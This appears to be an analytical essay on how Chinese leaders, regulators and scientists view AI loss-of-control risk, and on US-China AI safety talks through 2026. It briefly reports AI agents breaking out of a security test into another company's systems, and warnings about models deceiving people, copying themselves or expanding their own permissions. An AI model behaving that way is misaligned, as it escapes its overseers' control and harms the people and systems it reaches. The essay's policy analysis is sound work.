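Xi Jinping is the most important Chinese leader to have raised the risk of losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control, and for a global framework based on consensus. Loss of control is the danger that worries the Western advocates, and Xi committed himself to managing it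 as the technology advances. Much of his language was familiar. Singer and colleagues found the same references to monitoring, warning and emergency response in the official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 is closer to the problem in the worked example. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" would turn into a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to take part in talks on robust rules under the United Nations, but did not say which rules China would accept.

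The statements that MIRI collected include one specific limit that Xi has accepted. He agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had asked more broadly in 2023 that humanity keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments".

Chinese regulators have described loss of control in more detail than the country's leaders have. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said nobody could rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reported, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines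 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour, and users should make the final decisions.

In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The phrase normally means a runaway increase in ability as AI improves itself, though jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may mistake it for the journal's own view.

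The context also makes the warning unlikely to lead to a call for a general halt. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a web summary of what appears to be the same article, puts the warning after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It then turns to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture investment. A government that speaks for countries with too little AI would find it awkward to ask for such a halt.

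An earlier commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026), discussed an incident from July 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary blamed America's market-led policy for the incident and treated it as proof that the risk was real. Zhong wrote that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI, but to speed up governance during development.

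None of these officials or publications gave their own probability. Zhong quoted Hinton's figure of 10 to 20%, then the view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that fears of an AI takeover largely project human behaviour onto machines. A regulator who cannot rule something out may think it 1% likely or 20% likely. In the worked example, a 1% estimate leads to racing, while a 20% estimate makes restraint attractive if the other country can offer some assurance.

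### What Chinese scientists have said

The scientists are blunter about the danger. At the Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. He also signed the call for a prohibition, which goes further than anything a Chinese official has supported.

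Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI (Guancha, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). His interview recommending slowing down a little (Peng and Zeng, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, 2026) first ran in January in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, so Chinese experts can evidently discuss the idea in public. In the People's Daily (2026) text, Zeng also doubted that today's main training method, which uses human feedback to shape a model's behaviour, would work on a superintelligence. He asked for an international body with real executive power. He also said that "developed countries" with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent blind development, which Chinese readers probably took to mean the United States above all.

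Xue has a similar concern, but he has expressed it more in policy documents than in warnings. In 2021, the expert committee he chairs issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He and Yao also helped write a 2024 article in the journal *Science* about a possible "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". He told the Sanders panel that he supports shared safety standards.

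Other Chinese scientists worry about AI without wanting to slow it down. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he later said one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. This could mean slower development, but his laboratory has pursued this by doing more safety research.

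Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's internet censorship system, proposed four rules for AI in November 2026. Xiao (2026) reported in *如何给智能体划边界？* that two of them would let AI improve itself but not approve its own evolution, and plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals. The other two would stop AI from expanding its resources or permissions by itself. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious, but he thinks it is dangerous because a system that puts its goal above its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle. His rules closely resemble the red lines that the IDAIS scientists wrote in Beijing. Fang's rules would permit recursive self-improvement as long as a human approved each stage.

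### Do the scientists speak for Beijing?

Sceptics say that these experts do not speak for the government, and some suspect that they talk about safety to reassure foreigners. The second suspicion is weak, because many of the remarks collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Experts generally avoid contradicting Party policy, but they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not decided.

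The first objection is stronger. The best evidence on it concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Western advocates had a small part in its origin. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm to remarks by Tegmark and supported the idea of a Chinese institute. CnAISDA was launched in Paris in February 2025. (MIRI gives the date as June 2025, which is when the Carnegie study appeared.)

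Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues found that the association's leading figures have access to China's leaders. These figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying; Xue, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet; and Yao, who has received a public letter of praise from Xi. The association's launch document called for scientific consensus on red lines and for early warning of systems that might pose existential risks. Only the English version mentions "early warning thresholds".

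But the study also noted that CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not test Chinese models itself, though some of its member institutions did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts' concern was genuine, but that the government probably backed them mostly to gain a place in international discussions. In mid-2025 they regarded the group as a minority in policy circles, where growth was a higher priority.

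Xi's Shanghai speech a year later suggests that China's leadership has picked up the group's vocabulary or come to it independently. Singer and colleagues gave one reason it might matter more in future. Chinese leaders can block foreign AI products from most of the population, so dangerous systems built by Chinese companies may worry them more, and a serious accident could quickly move their attention from growth to risk. That would fit Tegmark's prediction that each country will regulate for its own sake. The study's main example of a foreign safety idea being adopted in China is a set of safety commitments signed by seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They are a domestic version of the commitments that developers had made at an international summit in Seoul, and neither version forbids a company to build superintelligence.

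## Why do critics doubt that China will accept limits, and what has Beijing done?

Critics doubt that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by "control" as Western advocates do, and they think Beijing sees talk of AI safety as a way to hold China back. They also point out that Chinese companies are trying to build the systems the advocates want to stop. In 2026 the Chinese government agreed to official talks on AI risks but rebuffed the most prominent American call to slow down.

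### What safety and control mean in China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Channing Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that this double meaning blurs the difference between keeping AI under human control and keeping the Party in power. Lee questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

The rules that most constrain Chinese developers today concern content. According to China Media Project, standards that the internet regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, update the questions monthly and guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed China's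 AI safety commitments helped with the standards. Such tests show what a model will tell users, but they would probably miss its ability to copy itself or deceive its developers.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, but his warning supports Tegmark less than it first appears to. Chen listed six kinds of risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to divide society. He wrote that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he did not mention human extinction. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, none of which requires slower AI development.

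Some officials may also be confident they could stop a rogue system. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo of the New York Times described the likely response as pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. That could work while the system is still on machines inside China. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reached another company's systems, and a Chinese system might likewise reach machines abroad before anyone cut the connection.

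The best reply to this doubt is that China can use the same system for political control and safety. Chinese companies must file a model with the regulator before they launch it, so if officials came to fear dangerous capabilities, they could add tests for them to that process. There are some signs of wider concern. An expert interviewed by China Media Project pointed to the Party's Third Plenum decision of 2024, which called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a passage on public safety. No document of that rank had used "AI safety" in this sense before. The regulator's latest framework also covers loss of control and biological risks. But Lee thinks the people who work on such risks have far less power than the security and industrial ministries.

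### Containment and chips

The two governments first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, which went badly. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips. A participant in later unofficial talks wrote in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that the Americans had dwelt on the misuse of AI, including by China. A few months after the Geneva talks, the United States hosted a meeting of AI safety institutes and did not invite China.

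Singer considers the Geneva talks a failure. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with the agreement later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. If that is right, the talks achieved something, though the agreement didn't require either government to give up anything it was known to want.

China's priorities in Geneva suggest a possible trade, "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should refuse, as it did in 2024. Safety is a good reason to refuse, because developers use advanced chips to train more powerful models, and easing the controls would give China the means to do so faster.

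Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's rise, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). Some Chinese observers told Geopolitechs that the United States proposes guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

Inspectors might need access to training data, model weights and code to verify an agreement on advanced AI, and some Chinese experts fear that American intelligence would use such inspections to collect secrets. Without inspections, though, promises would be hard to check. Many also doubt that an American commitment would survive a change of president or a hostile Congress. A deal between two powers would also be hard to reconcile with China's claim to speak for developing countries through the United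 Nations.

These suspicions apply more to some proposals than to others. A plan to slow every country's progress while the United States keeps its chip controls would preserve an American lead. A prohibition on superintelligence would restrict American companies first, since they are closer to building it, and Chinese companies could keep catching up below that level. Tegmark also opposed using AI to stay ahead of China. So a prohibition, the advocates' strongest demand, is less open to the charge of containment than a slowdown, but it probably needs more intrusive inspections.

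### What Chinese laboratories want to build

A leaked transcript from May 2026 makes it harder to maintain, as American commentators used to, that Chinese companies aren't seriously trying to build AGI. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that AGI was his goal. Thompson (2026), who interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI*, also noted more Chinese papers on AI that could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told him that Moonshot shares DeepSeek's goal and that other companies discuss recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously.

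Zhipu is the most awkward case for the advocates. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments made in Seoul. But Zhang's signature has not visibly changed what the company is trying to build. By 2026 it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", although the red line on self-improvement requires human assistance as well as approval.

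American companies have much the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the UN campaign's call for red lines, and a year later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the most intelligent model in the world. A company's ambitions also don't determine what its government will permit. Beijing's main AI policy, "AI+", promotes wide use of the technology. According to Lee, its targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices are more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could probably get much of the benefit of wide use without superintelligence, so it might lose less from a prohibition than Washington assumes. But its leaders have little reason to negotiate about superintelligence if they don't expect it soon.

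Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to arrive slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often expect a sudden advance in software. Each view suits its country's resources, since China is short of chips but strong in robotics.

Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can borrow American work on alignment and security. If he is right, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy, and China would slow somewhat without agreeing to anything. The effect might not last long, because estimates Geopolitechs collected in May put Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. Once they caught up, their developers would have to decide for themselves how fast to go.

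Matt Sheehan of Carnegie told Thompson that the pressure to race is real, but he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the other. A smaller advantage would help the advocates by making restraint easier. In the worked example, when the value of coming first falls from 10 to 6, the risk at which two restrained countries would both stay restrained falls from about 5.5% to about 2%.

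### Whether Western persuasion works in China

Jacques Thibodeau, who posts as jacquesthibs, stated his objection in the title of an earlier post, "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China". In November 2026 he said that Chinese AI companies seemed to him to have begun believing in AGI but not in superintelligence, and he suspected this shapes how they think about risk. People who don't expect superintelligence have no strong reason to sign a ban on it. He added that opinion can shift quickly, as it has to some extent in the West.

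There is some evidence that Western arguments reach Chinese readers. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI collected more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four Western essays. The summaries were generally urgent and treated the essays as credible, but they often left out US-China competition and Party control. This is a problem for Tegmark, whose main argument is that superintelligence would end the Party's rule. He may be able to make that case to officials in private, but Chinese newspapers are unlikely to report it.

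Kyle Chan thinks foreigners should expect concern about AI to grow inside China, as it did over climate change, a history he tells in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026). China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding commitments for years, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem and should act first. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western conspiracy to slow the country's development. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China. In 2006 they reported that it was already threatening food security and fragile ecosystems. By 2011 clean technology was a core part of the five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy had faded, possibly in part because of censorship.

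Chan concludes that Chinese leaders must come to see AI safety as a domestic priority, and that they can do so without believing that superintelligence is near. China's shift on climate is good evidence that its suspicion of containment can change. But eighteen years passed between the founding of the climate panel and the Chinese report, and many of the advocates think they have far less time. Clean technology also gave China a huge export industry and reduced its need for foreign oil, while a ban on superintelligence offers no comparable reward. Even after China's leaders were convinced, their first international carbon target, in 2009, limited emissions per unit of economic output and let total emissions keep rising. The equivalent for AI would be closer to safety conditions on continued development than to a ban.

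### What the two governments did in 2026

| Date | Occasion | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Official talks in Geneva | No immediate agreement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet | Agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | Agreement to set up official talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | An AI dialogue, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents |
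| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |

After Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors and could begin within eight weeks. On 10 September, Thorbecke still described the talks as upcoming.

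Chinese experts who commented on the May visit mostly wanted narrow cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included loss of control among the subjects for talks, but said China would not let Washington bring it under rules that the United States had written alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises their views and those of two other Chinese commentators, and none of the summaries includes a ban on superintelligence.

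On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that leading laboratories must slow how fast they improve their models. He wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require China's cooperation, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. But Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he supported keeping the chip controls. He was asking China both to slow down and to accept permanent second place, which made it easy to call his proposal containment.

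Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported this as a rejection of those calls. But Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security, and he rejected that claim more clearly than he rejected slowing down.

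State media went further, with Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) quoting Chinese analysts who said the American companies wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for their competitors. The newspaper pointed out that news of Anthropic's plans for a record share offering had appeared the day before the essay, and the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. These are fair reasons to doubt that Anthropic would slow down, but they are irrelevant to whether slower development would be safer.

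Other observers thought Beijing mainly objected to who would set the terms. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Lim (2026) argued in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal part in setting AI standards.

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Despite the American name, the officials will discuss AI as a whole, and neither text mentions limits on superintelligence as the advocates use the term.

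Neither government agreed to slow down. Lee reports that Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Trump had also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". No American official publicly offered China a reciprocal slowdown, so the year's events are weak evidence of whether Beijing would have accepted one. They are stronger evidence against Tegmark's prediction that China would stop its own companies without waiting for a treaty, because those companies were still openly pursuing AGI.

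Both governments expected another round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs found that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. It is unclear from the American remarks what the guardrails are, whether officials held the November round, or whether they agreed on anything there.

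Americans who visited China in 2026 were more hopeful. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, who work at three American policy organisations, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April arguing that loss of control threatens both countries. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they reported that there was a basis for structured talks. They met officials and researchers but named none of them, and they described their own presentations more fully than the Chinese replies. Cognitive Revolution's host spent two weeks in the country and, in *Nathan Goes to China*, argued against the common American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety.

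A comparison of test results is better evidence of common ground than either trip. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's.

### Did the advocates influence any of this?

A US Treasury official told reporters on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. That was five days before the Sanders panel and more than two weeks before Sanders asked the presidents to discuss red lines, so neither could have put AI on the agenda. The IDAIS scientists had ended their London meeting on 19 April with a warning about non-state actors, which also became Bessent's main theme. But their warning came only five days before the Treasury official spoke, which is very little time for a statement to change a government's agenda.

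Anthropic's Mythos model is a more likely cause of the renewed official talks. It could find software flaws and apparently turn them into working attacks, and Geopolitechs suggests that this alarmed Washington enough to resume them. Bessent had warned that AI could help people attack American banks on a large scale. Officials seem to have acted when a model demonstrated one of the dangers that the advocates had been describing for years.

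There is a stronger case that the incident channel, which resembles the Venice scientists' request, came from unofficial talks. Xiao and Cai both recommended a way to communicate about incidents four months before the governments agreed to one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for the channel before Trump and Xi met. That suggests staff had prepared it in advance. Such staff often take ideas from experts, but nobody has shown that they did so here.

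Unofficial contacts also continued during the two years without official talks, and they have begun to address slowing AI development directly. In October 2026 a delegation from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the group's discussions in America covered international efforts to slow the development of more powerful systems. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.
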